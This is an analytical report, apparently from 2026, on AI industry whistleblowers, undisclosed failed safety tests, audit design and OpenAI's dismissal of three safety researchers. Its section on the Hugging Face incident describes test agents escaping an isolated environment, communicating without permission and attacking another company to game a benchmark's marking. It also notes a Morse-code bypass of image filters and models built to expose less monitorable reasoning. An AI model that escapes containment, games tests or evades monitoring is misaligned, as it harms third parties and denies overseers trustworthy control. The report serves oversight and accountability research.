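The article draws on more than two dozen sources, but they may not be independent witnesses, because colleagues hear the same rumours and discuss the same alarming results. It gives no test scores and doesn't identify the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the sources saw one frightening result or dozens of separate ones. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that the Axios report gave no response from executives to the allegation that they would put profits first.

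The disclosure quickly reached people with some power to act on it. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible for Congress to wait until the following year. In premarket trading that morning, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial public offering price for the first time. The timing doesn't show that the article caused the fall, but a listed company has an obvious new reason to fear exposure, since its share price could drop.

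### Failed tests that nobody hears about

The Free Press Journal calls GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The public certainly rarely hears about such cases. A company that finds a fault, fixes it and launches a month late has little reason to tell anyone, and reporters have little reason to write about it. Employees who see their bosses overrule a warning may be angry enough to talk. Insiders brought four cases to public attention: Bard, the rushed tests of GPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot Designer and the early use of GPT-4 in India.

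An invented example shows how much uneven publicity could distort estimates of how often companies overrule failed tests. Suppose 100 AI products fail a serious safety test, and companies act on 80 of the failures and overrule 20. If the public hears about 5% of the first group and 50% of the second, it will know of four failures that companies acted on and ten that they overruled. Someone who counted only the known cases would conclude that companies overrule about 71% of failed tests, when the true figure is 20%.

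The bias can also make overruling look rarer than it is. Companies may advertise their caution, as OpenAI arguably did when it let its head of safety systems discuss GPT-6.1 Astra, while non-disclosure agreements and fear keep the worst cases secret. Suppose companies acted on 80 failed tests and overruled 20. If the public heard about 25% of the first group and 10% of the second, it would know of 20 and two, and the apparent rate of overruling would be 9% instead of 20%.

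The known cases show that companies sometimes act on failed tests and sometimes don't, but not which is more common. They also leave out a large group of cases in between, where a company changes the model and then releases it. Anthropic responded to Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 this way, and most people would never have learned of the warning if the company had left it out of a long technical document.

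Companies could make it much easier to estimate how often failed safety tests change releases by publishing how many of their models failed a test, and how many of those they fixed, delayed, cancelled or released unchanged. Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to explain why the company went ahead with the models they cover, but it doesn't require a count of the releases that Anthropic delayed or cancelled.

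## AI whistleblowers: what they reported and what changed

People who say that a whistleblower "had an impact" can mean four different things. The disclosure may have attracted attention from reporters, regulators or legislators. The company may have fixed, restricted or withdrawn a product. The company may also have changed its own rules, such as its employment contracts or how it reviews research. Or legislators may have changed the law. Attention can lead to the other three, but often it doesn't.

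AIWI has published accounts of six named whistleblowers at AI and technology companies. The table sorts what happened after each disclosure, according to these accounts, into the four outcomes. The whistleblower didn't necessarily cause these events.

| Whistleblower | Attention | Product | Company rules | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Press, regulators, Senate staff | Some prompts blocked | None listed | None listed |
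| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Press, five senators | None listed | Exit agreements changed | Possible influence in California |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Press, courts | Recall, link unproven | None listed | None listed |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Press, Congress, open letter | None listed | Research reviews and staff exits changed | None listed |
| Jack Poulson, Google | Press, regulators | Search engine cancelled | None listed | None listed |
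| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Press, legislators | None listed | None listed | Claimed influence in the EU and UK |

Poulson spent about a month asking Google to explain a censored search engine it was secretly building for China, and then resigned. Google cancelled the project, but other employees had protested too, so it's hard to say how much he contributed to that decision. Haugen disclosed documents showing that Facebook knew its products caused harm and concealed it. These two cases have less to do with AI testing than the other four do.

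### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Copilot Designer was a Microsoft tool that used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to make pictures from written prompts. Jones, a senior software engineer at Microsoft, hadn't worked on it. He red-teamed it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024).

He first reported a technique that he believed got past DALL-E 3's safety filters. He told his managers on 1 December 2023, and they sent him to Microsoft's internal system for reporting security incidents. The team there replied the same day, in a message published by GeekWire, that it monitored threats to Microsoft's own network and accounts. It suggested that he try OpenAI's website and closed the case.

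Jones reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 December and says he heard nothing. Five days later he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. By his account, his manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded he delete the letter and would explain why. He deleted it but never received the explanation.

The security team handled attacks on Microsoft, and the model belonged to another company, so each office could truthfully tell Jones that the problem was someone else's responsibility.

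In late January 2024, fake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread online, and Jones wrote to Washington state's attorney general and three members of Congress. Microsoft and OpenAI both replied that they had investigated his technique and that it didn't bypass their filters. Microsoft also said that a senior product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI.

That reply didn't address his other complaint, that Copilot Designer produced disturbing pictures without any trick. On 6 March he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and to Microsoft's board. According to O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, he told the FTC that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced sexualised images of women. "Pro-choice" produced demons eating babies. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reports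 that CNBC reporters tried his prompts on the standard version and got nearly all the same results. The companies may have been right about the original technique, but Jones was right that the product made disturbing images without it.

Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer. Since the company had refused, he asked it to warn users and to change the Android app's age rating, which was "E for Everyone". He also wanted an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents. According to WHDH, he objected to the tool being marketed as safe, even for children.

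By 8 March Microsoft had blocked several of his prompts, including "pro choice" and "four twenty". The tool also refused to draw children with assault rifles and warned users that repeated violations could get them blocked. It still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters.

Jones had complained to Microsoft, OpenAI and politicians for three months, but Microsoft blocked these prompts within two days of the new letters and the press coverage. The company said it constantly monitors and adjusts its filters, though routine adjustments are unlikely to have reached those particular phrases that week by chance. Among the six cases, this is the best evidence that a disclosure changed an AI product.

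The change was small, though. Blocking a phrase doesn't alter the underlying model, and users may get similar pictures by rewording the request. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) says Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes. The paper overlooks the blocked prompts, but whether blocking them was a significant change is debatable. Microsoft never withdrew the tool, and it isn't publicly known whether the company or the FTC acted on any of the requests in Jones's letters, according to AIWI's *Shane Jones*.

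A shortage of staff might explain the delay. Jones said that the Copilot team received more than 1,000 complaints a day and that colleagues had told him it lacked the resources to investigate them all. The cost of a repair seems a less likely explanation, because Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT used the same image model but had safeguards that already dealt with many of these problems.

Jones also alleged that Microsoft and OpenAI knew about the problems before they released the tool. If so, they released it despite a failed test. Anyone could check the tool's output by entering a prompt, but confirming what the companies knew at launch would require internal records, and the allegation remains unproven.

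He kept his job at Microsoft. OpenAI later thanked him publicly for discovering that people could get forbidden images by writing their requests in Morse code.

### Exit agreements at OpenAI

Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

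OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. His shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and press estimates valued them at $1.7–2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Zvi wrote that the public hadn't heard of these agreements before because everyone else had signed and so couldn't talk about them.

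Vox published an investigation on 17 May, and the next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wouldn't cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known about the clause that allowed this. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI removed the ban on criticising the company from its standard exit agreement and promised to release former employees from theirs, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

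By one estimate on the forum LessWrong, more than 500 people may have signed agreements not to criticise OpenAI. Only five have publicly confirmed that the company released them. The small number is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because most former employees have little reason to announce that they are free to criticise it.

OpenAI gave way on the equity much faster than Microsoft did on Copilot Designer. People could understand the complaint against OpenAI without knowing anything about AI, and the company's own contracts could prove it. The disclosure also affected a competitor, Anthropic, which said that July that it had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since 1 June and wouldn't enforce the old ones.

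But a former employee without a non-disparagement clause, though free to call OpenAI reckless, may still face legal trouble for handing over test results or other documents that support the claim. Kokotajlo pointed out that he still had to keep the confidentiality promises he had made when he joined.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, asked AI companies for four commitments in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton and Kokotajlo, 2024): to stop enforcing bans on criticism, provide an anonymous way to report concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other methods fail. They accepted that employees should use an anonymous process first once one existed, provided it reached the board, regulators and an independent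 organisation with relevant expertise.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial, and it pointed to the anonymous hotline it had opened about two months earlier. Google didn't respond to reporters. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. Its January 2026 revision at least partly addressed eight of the campaigners' 13 recommendations, according to The Information, as quoted by AIWI.

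In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. It isn't publicly known whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

None of this concerned a particular product that had failed a test, and AIWI lists no release that OpenAI delayed because of it. A separate disclosure was more closely related to a release decision. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, based on more than 250 interviews. One allegation is that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety committee.

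If that is right, the company skipped the review instead of overruling it, which can have the same effect. AIWI includes no reply from Microsoft and lists no change in how the companies approve such tests. GPT-4 had been public for two years when the Journal published its report in March 2025.

### Lukasz Krupski and Tesla

Krupski prepared Tesla cars for customers in Norway. At a motor show, he burned his arm pulling a flaming component out of a Model 3 in a hall that held hundreds of Teslas. Elon Musk, the chief executive, thanked him by email and invited him to send more feedback. Krupski told him about flammable materials and missing fire extinguishers in the service area.

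Within weeks, Krupski found monitoring software on his work laptop, according to AIWI's *Lukasz Krupski*. His manager told him that his emails to Musk, which Musk had invited, had caused problems. Tesla moved him to a less visible position and gave him an official sanction.

In late 2021, Krupski discovered that he could open almost any Tesla file. Some contained customers' complaints that their cars had braked or accelerated unpredictably while driving themselves. He reported this to the SEC and the US vehicle safety regulator in November, and Tesla dismissed him the next month. He later gave the German newspaper Handelsblatt internal documents covering about 2,400 complaints of unexpected acceleration, 1,500 of unexpected braking and 1,000 accidents.

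We can't tell from those totals how often the software failed, because we don't know how far the cars had driven, and some drivers who press the wrong pedal sincerely believe that the car accelerated by itself. But thousands of similar complaints are a good reason to investigate, and the files included a 2018 presentation showing that Tesla knew about them. Handelsblatt contacted customers, who confirmed their complaints and said that Tesla hadn't responded adequately. AIWI's account includes no response from Tesla to the safety allegations.

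Handelsblatt published its investigation in May 2023, and that December Tesla announced a recall of two million vehicles. AIWI claims in its announcement of the collection that Krupski's reports contributed to the recall, but its detailed account gives evidence only that the recall came in the months after the newspaper's investigation. By then, the regulator had had his report for two years. It could also have learned about the faults from crashes or from drivers. Records of what prompted the recall could show whether his reports contributed.

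Krupski won twice in the Norwegian courts in 2024. One ruling overturned an injunction that had stopped him from sharing the data with regulators or the press. The other found that Tesla had unlawfully retaliated and awarded him compensation. In total he received 150,000 kroner, or about £10,000. A penalty of that size is unlikely to deter a company that expects a whistleblower's evidence to cost it millions. When AIWI wrote its account, Krupski was still unemployed and raising money from the public for his living and legal costs.

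### Timnit Gebru and Google

In 2020, two years after Gender Shades, Gebru co-led an AI ethics research group at Google. That November, an executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered her to retract a paper about the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it, according to Simonite in Wired.

According to Fortune (2020), Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the company's reviewers had found that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication." He complained that it left out too much relevant research, including ways to make models more efficient and recent work on reducing bias.

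The two sides also disagree about how she left. Dean said Google had accepted her resignation, because she had told managers she would leave if they didn't meet her demands about the paper. Gebru said Google fired her over an email to an internal diversity group in which she criticised the process, according to O'Brien.

After a three-month internal investigation, Google announced changes to its diversity policies and to how it handles employee departures and reviews "sensitive" research, AIWI reports. The paper came out at an academic conference and became well known, and Google's attempt to stop it probably brought it more readers.

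The paper discussed earlier studies of problems such as the energy that language models use, and it contained no new experimental results, according to a passage from Wired in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*. Google therefore wasn't hiding a failed test. Researchers could honestly disagree about whether the paper covered those studies fairly. Her case is still relevant to safety testing because managers who can block a critical paper may also be able to block a critical test report. The changes to the review process mattered for that reason, but they left Google to decide whether to block a paper.

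### Dismissals that the companies explain differently

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. This account comes from *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for stronger legal protection. Koch founded AIWI.

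The timing is suspicious but can't prove retaliation. If a company dismisses 5% of its employees each year for reasons unrelated to safety, an employee who raises a concern has about a 0.6% chance of losing the job by coincidence within six weeks. That is unlikely for any one person, but if 1,000 employees raised concerns, the company would dismiss about six of them in that time even without retaliation. Knowing when OpenAI began to investigate the complaint against the executive, and how it had treated other people after similar complaints, would help show whether OpenAI retaliated. The same kind of evidence would help with the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

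Briahna O'Neill, a former software manager at Wisk, Boeing's air taxi company, claims in a lawsuit that executives pushed to reduce testing that the US aviation regulator required for flight-critical AI software, in order to meet deadlines. She says Wisk fired her for objecting. Her claims are unproven, and OECD's *Whistleblower Sues Boeing's Wisk Over Rushed AI Air Taxi Software Testing*, an AI-generated summary, includes no reply from Boeing or Wisk. It mentions no accident or injury.

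If O'Neill is right, her case would be easier to prove than most warnings about AI, because a court could compare the required tests with the ones Wisk ran and planned.

A former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI has also sued the company. His allegations, like O'Neill's, are unproven. Lawsuits are slow, but they can make internal test results public, as New Mexico's case against Meta did.

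### Why all six cases had "company impact"

According to AIWI, 100% of its named cases led to company impact, but this figure can't show that whistleblowing nearly always works.

AIWI built its collection from public sources, so it couldn't include a whistleblower who had attracted no attention. It also counts greater public or regulatory scrutiny as company impact. The company impact figure would therefore be 100% even if none of the six companies had changed anything. AIWI does acknowledge that the effectiveness of the changes is uncertain.

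The cases are also a poor basis for estimating a success rate, because AIWI was looking for useful stories about whistleblowers. It found more than 70 cases and has so far published the six named ones and 16 anonymous ones, choosing those that concerned AI safety or the leading AI companies.

An invented example shows what such a collection can miss. Suppose 500 employees report safety problems to their managers, who fix 200 of them. Of the other 300 employees, 290 give up and ten go to the press. All ten get attention, but only two get the product changed. If attention counts as "impact", a collection of the ten press stories would show impact in 100% of cases. Yet managers fixed 40% of the problems, and fewer than 1% of the employees they ignored eventually got a fix. The collection would understate how often managers fix problems and greatly overstate how often employees get a fix after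 being ignored.

Six cases are also very few. Even if they were a random sample, a true success rate of only 61% would produce six successes out of six about 5% of the time.

AIWI invited the whistleblowers to review and endorse the accounts, but it didn't ask the companies to corroborate them. It quotes some of the companies' public statements, which show that Microsoft disputed part of what Jones said, but it includes no company response to other claims. If asked to comment, a company would presumably have tried to protect its reputation, but it might also have supplied a date or document that corrected the story.

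The claims about what caused policy changes are also inconsistent. The AIWI announcement says Kokotajlo's case influenced several pieces of legislation, including a California law, but later says the direct link to policy is unknown.

Under the stricter scale, the outcomes included a product change in three of the six cases, a change in company rules in two, and a possible effect on the law in two. The evidence that whistleblowers caused the change is reasonably good for Microsoft's blocked prompts and OpenAI's exit agreements, and weaker for the rest. Still, Google would hardly have reviewed its handling of departures that winter if Gebru had left quietly.

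### The anonymous cases

The 16 anonymous cases cover the year to February 2026. AIWI lists seven about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic, although its summary has six for OpenAI and five for xAI. Many have little to do with testing, such as those about a delay in building data centres, the departure of half of xAI's founders and OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics.

When AIWI records what each story led to, it often lists events that merely happened afterward. For the reports that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth model wasn't ready, it lists a 3.2% fall in Meta's share price and about 600 layoffs. Share prices move for many reasons, and news reports don't usually cause layoffs of that size.

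In February 2026, former xAI employees told the Washington Post that safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the company's tools could produce sexual images of children. French police raided xAI's offices days later, but the article may not have prompted the raid. AIWI lists the raid as an outcome of the article. It also credits an article from the previous September with triggering a criminal investigation in France. If the earlier article did trigger that investigation, the police already had a reason for the raid before the February article came out.

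In the strongest anonymous case, a Meta employee gave Reuters an internal document of about 200 pages that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in romantic or sensual conversation. Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved it. After Reuters published the story in August 2025, Meta confirmed that the document was real, revised it, and overhauled its policies for teenagers who use its chatbots. The leak evidently changed Meta's rules and probably changed how the chatbots behaved, though we would need tests from before and after to know by how much.

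Meta's own document, Jones's prompts and OpenAI's contracts were all hard to dispute, which may be one reason those companies responded. Three cases are too few to support a general rule, particularly since Krupski supplied thousands of documents without a proven effect on Tesla's cars. But an employee who can show a problem instead of only describing it should probably do so, after getting legal advice.

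Speaking anonymously doesn't fully protect employees. According to a report from a single source, OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal messages, emails and documents, then gave it news articles to work out which employees had access to the leaked information. If the report is accurate, a leak that only three people could have made is risky even if the journalist never reveals a name.

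### General warnings and specific failures

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Other insiders had left with warnings earlier in the year, including an Anthropic researcher who quit partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026).

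Coxon's statement is evidence of what some well-informed people believe, and people who give up good jobs over a belief are probably sincere. But it warns about the whole technology and doesn't identify a test that Anthropic ignored. Executives can't use it to find the fault in a particular model, and investigators can't confirm it from the company's records. It could still persuade legislators that the risk warrants a law.

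When Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he made a general complaint that safety had lost priority. He also said that his team was struggling to get enough computing power, after OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Neither complaint describes a failed test, but someone with access to the company's records could check the second.

None of the six named whistleblowers disclosed a specific failed test of an AI model in time to stop the model's launch. Jones and Krupski reported on products that customers were already using.

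In April 2025, eight anonymous sources familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. Some testers said they had found certain dangerous capabilities only two months into an earlier six-month test. They also said that OpenAI tested earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. Someone could check these claims against the test logs and release dates. AIWI lists public debate and questions from Congress among the results, but no delayed release or return to longer tests.

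## Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic: access, redaction and three dismissals

Outside evaluators see only what a company lets them see, and they often have to learn from staff what to ask for. If they could examine the company's test results and decisions for themselves, employees might not need to risk their jobs to reveal an ignored failure. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about how they had talked to outsiders.

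### What an audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false picture of the rest. A company may protect its public chatbot well while giving an internal model wider permissions and weaker safeguards. It may also relax a filter or connect a new tool soon after the auditors leave. Auditors would examine the models, the computing hardware and how the company makes safety decisions. They would read meeting minutes and approval emails, and interview staff to check whether the company follows its written policies.

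The plan has four levels of assurance, which describe how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Moderate | Months | Test logs, decision records and staff in several departments | Problems outside their samples, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
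| High | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Everything, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At the moderate level, auditors could confirm that a company had followed its own release rules and notice if it had published only favourable results. Brundage and colleagues recommended limited assurance as the minimum for every frontier developer, and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought the two highest levels weren't feasible yet.

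Auditors at the moderate level still have to rely on samples. Suppose a company ran 200 safety tests in a year and wrongly ignored five failures. Auditors who open 20 test records at random have a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five. If an employee tells them which records to open, they will find all five. If the company left those five tests off the list it gave the auditors, random sampling can't find them, but the employee can still tell the auditors about them.

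The plan also sets conditions for independence. Lead auditors would hold no direct shares in the company they audit. Because so many AI experts own shares, other specialists could take part if they declared theirs. The fee wouldn't depend on the result, but auditors would still want to be hired again. One possible remedy is to pay them from a central pool, as in the Gujarat trial, and Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Some other professions treat a client who provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence. AI has so few leading developers that this limit would be hard to copy, since an auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each.

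Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models, so they could benefit from more demand for audits. But the conditions would also restrict their employers.

Brundage and colleagues call whistleblower protection a complement to audits, because a company is less likely to mislead people if its staff can safely tell the government about it. Their audits also rely directly on employees. At the lower audit levels, auditors interview staff, and at the top level they would offer bounties to whistleblowers who reveal undisclosed computing power. The top level would also use tamper-evident records and hardware checks, but much of that technology isn't ready.

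### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI didn't realise its agents were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a test done only before public release would not have covered it.

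OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and let them talk to staff. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that their work informed the company's analysis.

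Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI marked the test, so that their cheating would look legitimate. News reports had often described the attack instead as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents had misunderstood the marking, and could have got a perfect score by cheating without attacking anybody. OpenAI might then have recorded an excellent benchmark result that the agents hadn't earned.

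The outside report also partly filled a gap in OpenAI's report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI hadn't published the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't publish them either, but they reported that OpenAI had told the agents to solve each task only by the intended method.

They also described an earlier warning. Heavy activity by agents caused an outage at OpenAI on 4 July, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some evaluations while it dealt with the weakness it had found, then approved a restart on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were again communicating without permission. The investigators had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI restarted too soon. OpenAI conceded in its own report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

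The agreement with OpenAI also excluded any assessment of the safeguards, the extent of the break-in, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes (Greenblatt, 2026). According to The Decoder, METR had called for a broader investigation, in which independent investigators would find out whether training had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months.

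OpenAI also had considerable control over what the investigators published. They could describe the general terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI gave feedback on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

The investigators stated at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. If OpenAI had cut something important and the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe the gap, the investigators could have used this statement to tell readers. Other evaluators could easily adopt the same safeguard. One of the noted redactions covers how OpenAI trained and used the research model, details that might have helped readers understand why it behaved so badly.

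The three investigators couldn't read everything in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. A small share of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They could check some of its work by hand, but they also needed OpenAI's employees to answer questions and collect data.

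### How OpenAI came to dismiss three researchers

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators. He and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had contributed to the 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but fragile.

The events behind their dismissal began in the summer of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Balesni shared it with colleagues, and by August he and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

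Meanwhile, OpenAI was deciding how much METR could see. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep intellectual property away from outsiders, while Korbak argued internally that METR might not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. He says he communicated with Greenblatt on both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

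On 1 September, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak. Security staff called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, around the start of October, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

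Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to mean the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

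Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately reported it. All three say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three for violating clear policies on sensitive information, and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". Its spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI described another breach of trust that the researchers hadn't mentioned in their statements.

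On 8 October the researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

### What neither side has shown

OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information it says the researchers mishandled, or explained the additional breach. It is also unclear what Wang did wrong if her access to the email wasn't the problem. The researchers say they never received a written explanation, which would make the accusation hard to rebut. OpenAI may have a legitimate reason not to publish details of a leak about a secret design, but it could have given those details to the researchers.

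The researchers haven't proved that OpenAI punished them for their views, either. Their evidence is mostly the timing and what they say OpenAI told them. Their public criticism doesn't fully explain the dismissals. Korbak had written on Twitter that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang had signed a petition for slower AI development along with 1,385 other people, who she guessed made up 8–10% of the staff at leading developers. If signing it were enough, OpenAI would presumably have dismissed more people.

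Korbak and Balesni stood out for their contact with Greenblatt. That contact is consistent both with OpenAI's account that they mishandled secrets and with their own account that the company wanted its staff to talk less to outsiders. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can discover a real breach of a rule it rarely enforces and then enforce it against people who have annoyed its managers.

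The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do limit the damage if somebody steals a phone. But they also erase the best evidence that a researcher's messages to an outside evaluator contained no secrets. OpenAI's explanation would look weaker if other employees it questioned had used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs.

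The dismissals can frighten other staff whichever account is right. Korbak, who is hardly a neutral witness, says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. The fear would be reasonable, because an engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, and is safest telling evaluators as little as possible. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how employees may interact with auditors. Whatever protection the law gives staff, such rules would help them cooperate without guessing what is allowed, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss him.

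### METR inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September, before the dismissals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. In October, Anthropic announced an agreement to give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. Anthropic said its employees should share information with METR, except in certain categories. One of these was model architectures, the internal designs of models, which Anthropic said had a high risk of leaking.

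Anthropic's instruction to employees to share information with METR may matter as much as the office space. It lets an employee tell METR about a bad test result without becoming a whistleblower, provided the result doesn't reveal anything in an excluded category.

But the exclusion covers the new designs that worried Balesni and Korbak. METR could test whether people can monitor a finished model even if METR didn't know how the model works inside. It would have more trouble learning early that a company had begun developing a less readable model, unless an employee was allowed to mention it.

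That month, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. The pilot examined some of what the Hugging Face investigation had left out. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company would soon announce continuing collaborations with several organisations.

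Reportedly, Anthropic limited what METR could learn and OpenAI limited what METR could publish. An evaluator that can't publish a flaw it finds can still urge the company to fix it. That is better than never finding the flaw, but the public has to trust that the company listened.

Both arrangements depend on the developer's willingness to continue. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to cut METR off. OpenAI denied that it was abandoning its commitment to outside evaluators. But an evaluator has a reason to be tactful if the company can drop that commitment when it dislikes the results. Taking no payment doesn't remove this pressure, because the evaluator still needs access to do its work.

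### How much to keep secret

A model's architecture can be very valuable to a competitor, and Brundage and colleagues point out that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen. An evaluator that works for several developers could also accidentally carry ideas from one to another. The pool of experts is small enough that people move between evaluators; METR, for example, has since hired Greenblatt.

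Secrecy can also serve safety, because keeping a dangerous technique secret may slow its spread. Outside experts feared that competitors would copy Astra's design, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expressed a similar concern about starting a race to build models that people can't monitor.

Companies already share valuable secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers, and Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting secrets in AI audits in similar ways. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, with legal penalties for leaks, and different auditors could examine different parts of the company. The board would receive the full report, and the company could publish a summary if the auditor confirmed that it was fair. An arbitrator would settle disagreements about redactions. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor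 could count the refusal against the company in the audit's conclusions.

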